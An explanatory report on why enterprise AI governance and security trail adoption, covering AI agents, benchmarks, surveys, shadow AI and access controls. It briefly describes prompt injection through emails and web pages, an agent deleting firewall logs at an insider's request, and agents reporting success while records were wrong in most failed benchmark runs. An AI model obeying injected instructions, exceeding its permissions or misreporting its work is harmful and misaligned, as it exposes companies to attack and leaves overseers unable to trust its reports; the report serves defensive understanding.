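# Why governance and security trail enterprise AI adoption, and how AI agents move from assisted to autonomous operation

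## From workplace chatbots to agents that act

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and records by which an organisation decides what it may use AI for, who is responsible for it and how to check it. Since the end of 2022, companies have adopted AI faster than they have built the governance or security for it. At first the AI only produced text, which a person read and then used or discarded. Many companies now also run AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan steps and use software tools to reach a goal. An agent can change a customer's record or send an email, often without a person approving that step.

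### Three steps since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). The chatbot was free during what OpenAI called a research preview, so employees could start using it at work without asking anyone. OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

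Employers also worried about what their staff typed into chatbots. In May 2023, Samsung Electronics banned employees from using such programs for work, just over a month after an engineer had reportedly uploaded sensitive information to ChatGPT. Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that the company's internal memo threatened offenders with dismissal. AI tools or agents that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge are called shadow AI. Such use can continue despite a ban, and anyone at Samsung who kept using ChatGPT for work after the memo was using shadow AI.

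In the second step, vendors built chatbots into office software that companies already paid for. In September 2023 CIO Dive reported that Google had put its Bard model into Gmail, Docs and Drive, where it could find and summarise files and pull information from email threads. Microsoft (2023) made its assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, generally available to enterprises on 1 November, with Visa, BP and Pfizer among the early customers. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Be Available for Enterprise Customers on November 1*, it could summarise emails, analyse data and rewrite text. The employer now chose the tool, which still gave its output to a person but could read company files, whereas a public chatbot had seen only what somebody pasted into it.

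Agents are the third step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Thirteen of the 30 were business platforms on which companies build agents for work such as sales, support or personnel. On some of these platforms, an incoming email or a database change can start the finished agent, which then runs without human involvement.

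The newer uses exist alongside the older ones. ChatGPT now has agentic features, so the same chat window can answer a grammar question and make a purchase on a website. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not foresee which of their requests will have real-world consequences.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so developers surround it with ordinary software that can, and usually with memory, data sources and a planning routine. When the task requires something from outside the model, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a single action, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a record. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is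 working from. The model then writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model stops.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) introduced a test of office work for AI agents. Shepard and Salimans both work at Zapier, a company whose software links business applications. Each task creates a small simulated company with customer records, spreadsheets and an inbox. In one example, given in full in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a message tells the agent that the Meridian Corp platform deal has closed. The agent must mark the deal as won, notify the right team under the company's routing policy, confirm the customer's tier, convert the currency if necessary and check for open support cases. It cannot ask anyone a question. It has two tools, one that searches a catalogue of the available software interfaces and one that sends a request to any of them.

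In a successful run, the model could search for a way to query the customer records, pick one of the results and send the query. The query returns three deals with similar names: Meridian Corp at €120,000, Meridian Solutions at $150,000 and Meridian Corporation at $95,000. In its next call, the model marks the first deal as won. Because the amount is in euros, the model requests the exchange-rate sheet, which lists a rate of 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate gives 120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. The tier sheet also has an old row and a new one, "Mid-Market" from December and "Enterprise" from January.

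The original message did not include the rule for where to send news of an Enterprise deal, so the model has to search the inbox for the email that contains it. The news goes to the executive team, and also to the support-escalation team if the account has a serious case open. There is such a case, but it is recorded under Meridian's parent account, so finding it takes another query. The agent then sends two emails and stops.

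Zapier's software then checks the records and the outgoing mail, and ignores the agent's own account of its work. The task counts as done only if the right deal is marked as won, both emails are correct and no notice has gone to any of three wrong teams.

An agent chooses each tool call based on the last result, and the same request may produce different calls on another day. A conventional automation script follows a path that a programmer fixed in advance, and a reviewer can read all of it before it runs. The company that deploys an agent can decide what the agent can access, but it cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

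### Errors in drafts and errors in actions

Suppose the model had used the December row and mistaken Meridian for a mid-market customer. A chatbot would have drafted a notice to the vice-president of sales, and an employee who knew the account could have corrected the address before sending it. The agent would have sent the email itself, and the executive team would have heard nothing. Staufer and colleagues similarly find that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

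The difference between chatbots and agents that act is sometimes one of degree. People approve bad drafts without checking them properly, and a wrong figure in a signed contract does the same harm whether a person or software entered it. Some actions are also easy to reverse. A clerk can reset the stage of a deal in seconds, though nobody can unsend an email announcing the change.

Wrong actions tend to spread because other people and programs treat a company's records as true. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a chain of agents in which one produces a false output and the later ones accept it as fact. It may take a while for anyone to notice. When Zapier examined failed runs, it found that the agent had reported success while the records were wrong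 in 72% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% of those of Google's Gemini. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, and the percentages may well have changed. A manager who relied on the agent's own report would have missed most of these failures.

### Governance, security and oversight

Governance concerns who makes decisions and who is accountable for them. Samsung's memo was governance because management decided which tools staff could use and what would happen to anyone who broke the rules. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write down who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

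Security concerns who can reach or misuse a company's systems and data. The same guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses gains the agent's access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. Even if the company had an excellent policy and a named owner for the agent, neither would have stopped the payments.

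Oversight concerns who watches an agent and can intervene. Among the products that Staufer and colleagues examined, ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Once Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, has started a task, the user cannot easily intervene until it has finished.

The basic security rule for agents is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a company sets up an agent to install software patches and lets it write almost anywhere on its machines. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider. If the agent had been able to write only to the places where patches go, it could not have deleted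 the logs, however the request was worded.

Unlike that insider, an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to be able to give the agent orders directly. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, a phishing email might contain text telling an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malicious software. The Meridian task shows why this is hard to prevent. That agent had to find an email and follow the rules in it, and an outsider who can write to the same inbox can supply their own rules. Staufer and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers demonstrated the problem in a real product, Comet, which could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from an injection but does not prevent one.

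### Three modes of operation

Three modes of operation cover most company use, though researchers have proposed finer scales of autonomy. In assisted mode, the AI suggests or drafts, and a person decides and acts. In supervised mode, the agent acts, but a person must first approve its plan or its consequential actions. In autonomous mode, the agent acts within set limits without a person approving each action, while people monitor it, handle exceptions and review its work afterwards.

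People already leave much of the detail of programming to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used a model to classify the decisions from transcripts, so the shares are approximate. The study also excluded runs without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial part of the tool's use and in which people presumably decide less.

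Organisations describe themselves as cautious about giving agents more autonomy. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews for the OECD with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person must review or approve its work before it continues. They mostly chose tasks whose results they could verify and whose errors were limited or reversible. The sample is small, and the organisations may have described their own practices favourably.

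### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the task duration at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Duration is the time a human expert would need, so the time horizon reflects the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the title of their METR post, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,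 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Progress is slower on work whose quality cannot be checked automatically. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much office work calls for this kind of judgement.

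AI models became much better during 2026 at office tasks with a checkable result. In April, the best model completed 9.9% of AutomationBench tasks, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November, reports 51.4% for that model and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On Zapier's leaderboard, the best model for each department reaches 68% in both marketing and operations, but 43% in human resources.

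These scores are all-or-nothing, so one misdirected email makes the whole task a failure. *AutomationBench-AA*, a version of the test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, gives credit for each objective within a task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed about 94% of the objectives, but its score fell to 79.3% once the firm stopped counting those completed in breach of the task's rules. Some small, older models broke no rules, probably because they completed so little.

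## How large the gap is and how well it is measured

Measuring how far governance trails adoption requires knowing how many organisations use AI and how many of those have a specified control over it. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, has the most reliable pair of figures, which cover British businesses. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted their answers by size, sector and region. The results therefore hold, within a margin of error, for British businesses in general, apart from sole traders and firms with no online presence.

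In this survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of doing so and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Ipsos asked these businesses whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* gives the question's full wording. Of the businesses asked, 24% said yes, 31% said they had none and planned none, and 38% chose "No – but we may implement these in the next 12 months". DSIT and the Home Office describe this last group as planning to implement them, which is stronger than the "may" in the answer.

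The 24% may understate how common security practices were among AI adopters, because the group also includes businesses that had only begun to think about AI and had little reason to secure it yet. Businesses with such practices were 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses. Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would be only 35% of adopters (7.4 ÷ 21). So at least about two-thirds of British businesses with AI tools had no specific security practices for them, or had a respondent who did not know of any.

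Part of the gap reflects a general weakness of small firms. More than half the businesses in the sample had fewer than ten employees, and only 36% of all businesses had any formal cyber security policy. Among large businesses, 89% had one and 45% had adopted AI tools. Ipsos also asked only about cyber security, so a firm with strict rules on using AI in hiring but no special security measures would have answered no. The survey counts both a shop with one ChatGPT subscription and a bank that runs agents as adopters.

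### What two Australian regulators found

A regulator can ask for a company's documents instead of relying on what survey respondents believe about it. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) asked 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers for their policies and the uses of AI that affected consumers as of December 2023. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers the 624 uses they reported and compares the scale of each firm's AI use with the maturity of its governance.

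Governance lagged behind AI use at two firms, ran ahead of it at four and roughly matched it at 17. Nine of those 17 had no specific AI governance, but they had very little AI. A survey of governance alone would have counted 11 firms as deficient, although only two of them made significant use of AI.

ASIC expected the gap to widen. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI, and only one of them appeared to have strengthened its governance first. The other 13 were strengthening governance while expanding their use of AI, or planned to. One firm in the review deployed a model that scored borrowers' credit risk. About ten months later, an internal report called the model a "black box" and noted missing documentation and a lack of monitoring. The firm kept using the model for several more months.

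That review is now dated, because generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, made up only 5% of the uses then in operation. The nearest thing to a follow-up comes from a different regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. APRA (2026) wrote to the industry that adoption was accelerating and that governance had "not matured at the same pace". Few firms had put their governance into practice, and systems for managing identity and access had not yet been adapted to AI agents. *APRA's call to action on AI governance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sparke Helmore, reports that an open letter from ASIC on 8 May 2026 echoed this view.

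APRA gave no counts and looked at larger firms than many in the earlier review, so its findings cannot be used to calculate a change from ASIC's figure of two firms in 23. APRA's letter does show that large, closely supervised companies also have the problem, which the British figures alone could not establish.

### What the industry surveys ask

Private surveys are more recent, and most of them cover agents. For a report published in January 2026, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected it to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. The contrast is weaker than it looks because it sets current governance against forecast use, and a company planning to deploy agents next year may reasonably not have finished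 preparing to govern them. "Mature" is also a matter of opinion. Deloitte gives audit trails and real-time monitoring as examples of mature capabilities, and a company with only one of these could have answered either way.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The survey is better designed in this respect because it asked the same people both a broad question and a narrow one about the present. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action. These answers are compatible, because a security team may know which databases an agent can query without having the record of each query that investigators need after an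 incident.

The most direct admission of a gap comes from the same survey, in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The survey doesn't show whether they have set them up since. And 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, that between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. In the interviews for the OECD, none of 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Both findings can be true, because acting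 within set rules is not unrestricted autonomy, and Vanson Bourne's five types of AI included predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps). Companies ran such software unattended long before ChatGPT, so the survey figures don't show how many companies have autonomous agents.

Pogorelec also reports that 87% of these managers wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same share said AI projects needed faster authorisation. A manager whose only complaint was slow approvals could have agreed with both statements.

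The accounting and consulting firm EY has published several surveys on the subject. It announced one in September under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight (EY, 2026).

*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion. Of the respondents, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. About half of the companies piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) adds that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Even in a random sample of 202 respondents, the margin of error on such figures would be up to seven percentage points.

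Two other EY surveys used different tests. In March and April 2025, EY (2025) asked 975 top executives in 21 countries about protocols for every part of its "Responsible AI" framework. In a survey reported in December 2026, EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 business and government leaders whether they had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

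IBM sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute. The edition that IBM (2025) announced covers 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the next edition, which covers 602 organisations. The share of organisations that appear to have AI under control differs greatly between the two editions.

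| What respondents said their organisation had | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal AI governance policy | 98% | Large US public companies, 2026 | Neely |
| Visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% | IT and security decision-makers, 2026 | Zorz |
| The ability to see and audit every agent action | 49% | The same people | Zorz |
| Access controls on AI models and data | 40% | Breached organisations, 2026 | IBM |
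| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | Breached organisations, 2025 | IBM |
| Protocols for all of EY's framework | About 33% | Top executives, 2025 | EY |
| Specific security practices for AI | 24% | British businesses using or considering AI, 2025 | DSIT and the Home Office |
| A mature governance model for agents | 21% | Leaders involved in AI programmes | Deloitte |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | Business and government leaders, 2026 | EconoTimes |

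The same company could have a policy, lack full audit trails and fall far short of the test that only 6% passed. The results also depend on who was surveyed. When asked nearly the same question, 98% of large American companies said they had a written policy, compared with 37% of breached organisations worldwide a year earlier.

### Sponsors, respondents and incidents

Several of the organisations behind these numbers sell services or products meant to close the gap. Deloitte and EY advise companies on governance. EY, which does a large part of its business in assurance, found that formal assurance reviews found problems in 92% of cases, according to Neely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends identity-based access controls for agents, and IBM advertises its data-security products below its article on the findings. OneTrust, which sells governance software, found that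 96% of respondents had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026).

The commercial link is looser for the survey of 1,100 security decision-makers. Zorz quotes an executive of Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions, as arguing that organisations put off limiting what their agents may do. That may well be right. A commercial interest influences which questions a survey includes and which answers reach the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers false. The British government and the Australian regulators, which sell no such products, also found controls missing.

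Survey respondents can overstate or understate the gap. A security manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to stress what is missing, while one responsible for the company's visibility into its AI has a reason to claim that visibility. Some respondents do not know the true answer. One firm that ASIC reviewed required staff to enter every model in a central register, so a manager asked in a survey whether the firm had an inventory of its AI would have said yes in good faith. When the firm responded to ASIC's request, it discovered models missing from the register.

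The meaning of "incident" varies between surveys as much as the meaning of "governance" does. In the survey that Zorz describes, three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, which could be an agent connecting to a system without security approval. CIO Dive describes an EY survey in which 45% of leaders reported confirmed or suspected leaks of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools. Neely gives a figure of 36% for AI incidents with material negative effects.

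The meaning of "AI-related breach" can vary even within one study. IBM reported in 2025 that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications, that one in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and that attackers had used AI tools in 16% of breaches. These figures cover events that call for different controls, such as a thief extracting data from a company's model, an employee pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot and a criminal writing a phishing email with AI.

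### Reading the IBM breach figures

In the 2026 study, about one in five of the 602 organisations reported an AI-related breach, which IBM defines as an attack on AI models or applications. Of those that did, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, which could lead readers to the stronger conclusion that missing controls cause AI breaches. Among all 602 organisations, only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data.

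Suppose that both questions measured the same thing. One-fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations with an AI breach, of which about 110 had no controls and 10 had them. Of all 602, about 361 had no controls and 241 had them. The breach rates follow:

- without controls, 110 ÷ 361, or about 31%
- with controls, 10 ÷ 241, or about 4%

On these numbers, organisations without controls were more than seven times as likely to report an AI breach. This calculation assumes that both questions cover the same controls, but one concerns *proper* controls and the other any controls *in use*. An organisation whose controls existed but failed could be counted in both the 92% and the 40%.

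The difference in breach rates depends heavily on the share of all organisations that had proper controls. If 20% had them, the breach rate would be 23% for organisations without proper controls and 8% for those with them. If 8% had them, both rates would be 20%. IBM's figures do not show which share is closer to the truth.

Hindsight makes the mismatch worse. Investigators look for what was missing after a break-in, so a company whose AI application has just leaked data will seldom conclude that its controls were proper. A company with identical controls and no AI breach has had no reason to reconsider them, and the same controls can therefore be judged proper there but not at the company that was breached.

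The sample also includes only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach. If good access controls stop an attack that would have been a company's only breach that year, the company never enters the study, and the success is not counted. For the same reason, the one-in-five figure is not the chance that an ordinary company will suffer an AI breach.

Other differences between the organisations could produce the pattern. Those that neglect access controls may neglect much else, and IBM traces many of the AI breaches to vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. Other errors could make the link between missing controls and breaches look weaker than it is. An organisation without any AI probably reports no access controls on it and cannot suffer an AI breach, which lowers the apparent breach rate among those without controls. Organisations with good controls may also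 notice more of the attacks on them. How limiting access works is a better argument for it, as in the example of the patching agent and the firewall logs.

### Whether the gap exists, how large it is and whether it is growing

The existence of a gap is hard to dispute. The British survey used a random sample, the Australian regulators examined companies directly, and most of the 1,100 security decision-makers admitted to deploying first. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all err in the same direction. But the finding is narrower than the headlines. Many companies use AI without controls designed for it, which doesn't mean that most companies have no governance at all or that every heavy user is behind.

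The size of the gap depends on which control is measured and in which companies, so a claim such as "80% of companies lack AI governance" means little without those details. The safest figure for businesses in general is the lower bound from Britain, where about two-thirds or more of businesses with AI tools reported no specific security practices for them in late 2025. The evidence for large companies is weaker, but it suggests that written policies are common and that far fewer companies can trace everything an agent does.

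Whether the gap is growing is the least certain part. IBM's two studies come closest to a repeated measurement, but their results are mixed. From 2025 to 2026, the share of organisations reporting an AI breach rose from 13% to about 20%, while the share of those lacking proper access controls fell from 97% to 92%. Even the rise in breaches is doubtful, because another 8% told IBM in 2025 that they did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. If all of them had been breached, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, and there would have been no rise. More companies also had AI to attack in 2026, so breaches could have become more common without any decline in controls.

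In an IBM survey reported by EconoTimes, 77% of technology executives said that AI adoption was outpacing governance. Their opinion is evidence of a widening gap, but it is not a measurement. The surveys provide better evidence that companies are allowing AI to do more, since 70% of the security decision-makers had dropped approval requirements that applied a year before. The gap would not have widened if controls had improved as quickly, and no survey here tracks the same control at the same companies over that year. DSIT and the Home Office introduced their questions on AI only in the 2025/2026 edition of their survey. If Ipsos repeats them, the next edition will allow a comparison over time between two random samples.

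## Why companies deploy first and govern later

The security decision-makers who admitted deploying AI before setting up safeguards presumably work at companies with purchasing rules and risk reviews. These procedures usually start when somebody asks to buy or launch something, but nobody made either request for much of the AI now used at work.

### AI that nobody bought

In April 2023, Samsung's chip division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT, as Jo reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). One employee pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have the chatbot write the minutes, according to Gordon. Neither employee needed a budget or had to install anything, so nothing prompted a review before the data left the company. In an internal survey that month, 65%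 of respondents considered services like ChatGPT a security risk, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

People often use an unapproved AI tool because it is the one they know. When Microsoft asked British employees why they did so, 41% said they were used to the tool from their private lives, and 28% said their company offered no approved option. Estimates of how many people use unapproved AI range from 27% of government professionals (Butler, *Shadow AI in government*, 2026) to 71% of British employees (Microsoft). Some widely quoted numbers don't measure unapproved use. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that "shadow AI" use has tripled to 45% of employees. But the underlying study, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), gives 45% as the share who regularly use any AI, "authorized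 or not".

Vendors also add AI features to software that a company has already approved. A company that approved ChatGPT for drafting before ChatGPT had agentic features could later have an agent that nobody had asked for. Business versions often let an administrator switch features off, but the administrator has to notice the new feature first.

Employees can now build AI tools as well. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) argues that agents let people create small tools with almost no effort, and that the scripts and automations an agent leaves behind are themselves unapproved software, some of which can run other agents. In the paper's model, the amount of this software grows exponentially once it produces new tools faster than the company retires old ones. If every 100 such tools lead to ten more each month and the company finds and retires five, the total grows by 5% a month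 and doubles in just over 14 months. Canale and Soulis offer the model as an argument, not a measurement. Its weak point is the assumption that tools keep producing tools, since many office automations do one job and create nothing.

Companies have also become less sure of what AI their staff use. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 enterprise leaders for AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. It found that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether employees were using unapproved generative AI, up from 6.3% a year earlier. For agents, the share was 21.1%. These figures do not measure how much unapproved AI is in use. Part of the rise may be healthy, because managers who have learnt that AI can arrive through a browser or an old program have good reason to be less certain than they were last year.

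### Reviews designed for slower projects

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that some of these organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS describes the policy as pushing their work "underground".

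Even if a company reviews an agent promptly, the product will soon change. According to the METR figures quoted earlier, the length of task that leading agents can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds and the vendor keeps moving its agent to the newest model, the agent will be able to handle tasks about ten times as long after a year, and about 1.8 times as long after a quarter. Instead of reviewing the agent on a fixed schedule, a company could review it whenever its model or tools change, provided the vendor announces the change.

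Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' cloud traffic, went from tracking 317 generative AI applications to more than 1,600 within a year, but the average organisation used only eight, up from six. A review team can assess eight products, though keeping up with changes inside them is harder.

When review is slow, some companies delay deployment. Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* reports that 86.9% of the organisations in AvePoint's survey had delayed generative AI projects, by nearly six months on average, because of concerns about data security and management. About as many had delayed agents. But while a licensed assistant waits for approval, an employee with work to finish can open a personal account, which exposes the company to the risk without the controls.

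Some organisations shorten the wait by sorting projects first. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, the chief data officer built a classification tree that sorts projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination determines a risk level and a set of controls, according to Markovic. In principle, low-risk projects then no longer have to wait behind high-risk ones.

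### Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Suppose launching an agent three months early saves a sales department $50,000 but adds a 2% chance of a breach that would cost the company $4 million. The expected cost of the breach is 0.02 × $4 million, or $80,000, so the early launch is expected to cost the company $30,000 more than it saves. If only a tenth of the loss would come out of the department's own budget, the department's expected cost is $8,000, well below the $50,000 it saves, so it will want to launch early.

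A security team can have the opposite bias, because it takes the blame for a breach but gets no credit for the savings. It may resist the same launch even if the launch would save the department $200,000 and leave the company better off. Giving security the final say would therefore still distort the decision, but toward too much caution.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that companies govern AI late because departments ignore the risks they create for the rest of the company. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. If that were the only reason, executives should be more cautious than frontline staff, because they are responsible for the whole company. Executives may feel pressure from competitors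 more strongly, or expect to have moved on before any harm occurs.

Companies may also see little reason to delay deployment because they believe their controls already work. In AvePoint's survey, 82.7% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to company data. But 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced such an incident in the past year. AvePoint suggests that organisations overrate their readiness when they have written policies but no proof that the controls work in practice.

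### Agents without a clear owner

In a real company, sales would probably have asked for an agent like the one that closed the Meridian deal. IT would run it, and support would write its escalation rule. If support changed that rule, each of the three could reasonably expect another to check that the agent still emails the right people.

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, and 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and answers for AI monitoring. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) also reports that 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Even where monitoring has an owner, the engineers who would notice a fault first may be unable to see what the agent is doing.

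Naming an owner for an agent does not help much if that person lacks the means to act. A sales manager who can't read an agent's logs or switch it off may first hear of a mistake from a customer. Agents that employees build for themselves have an obvious owner at first, but they can keep running without one after the employee changes jobs.

### Access rules made for people and fixed programs

Access controls determine whether an account may open a file or change a record. Companies also rely on employees' judgement. A clerk who may read every contract will not normally follow an emailed instruction to send them all to a stranger. A conventional program has no judgement, but its excess permissions often go unused because nothing in its code needs them. An agent could use any permission it holds, and a prompt injection can influence which ones it uses.

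The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use the access its user already has. Canale and Soulis describe agents on work laptops that install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services with all the user's rights. Other agents have a non-human identity, an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that only 46% of organisations in IBM's 2026 breach study secured such identities in their AI workflows.

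Security software made for ordinary programs can also have trouble recognising an agent, because many programmers' tools also keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested detection methods on 12 synthetic agents and on programs that behaved the same way but contacted a non-AI service. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of these lookalikes. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them. It found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that ran only now and then in about one scan in three. They tested on a single workstation, so the results show how detection can fail but not how often it would fail across a company.

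Older controls still work on agents to some extent. Least privilege, for example, limits an agent just as it limits any other program. But applying it takes more effort than letting the agent use an employee's account, because somebody has to work out what access the agent needs.

### Trial access that stays open

In early 2026, attackers broke into the internal systems of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool. A Vercel employee had signed up for an app from Context.ai with a work account and granted it broad permissions over the company's Google Workspace, according to a security executive quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. The app received an OAuth token, a digital key that gives one application access to another. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The stolen token let the attackers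 in without the employee's password or a second login check, and they exposed settings from a reportedly limited number of customers' projects.

During a trial, giving a tool broad access saves time because nobody yet knows which files it will need. Once the tool works, removing a permission might break it, so an administrator who does this risks complaints and gets no credit if all goes well. IT Brief New Zealand reports that such connections often persist long after setup, largely invisible to central security teams. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) likewise finds that unapproved AI applications often stay in companies for long periods.

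Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports that about 51% of the 2,000 people surveyed by the security company BlackFog had connected AI tools to other systems without IT approval. It is much less clear how many of these connections companies later narrow or remove, and a single breach can't show this. If every trial permission had an expiry date, access would at least end unless somebody asked to extend it.

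### What happens after a ban

A ban removes an AI tool from company devices, but employees still have the same work to do and can use the tool on their own phones. Samsung's 2023 ban covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, Jo reported. An employee who retyped a question on a private phone would have left Samsung no record to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to reduce shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it, because they cannot expect to block every AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

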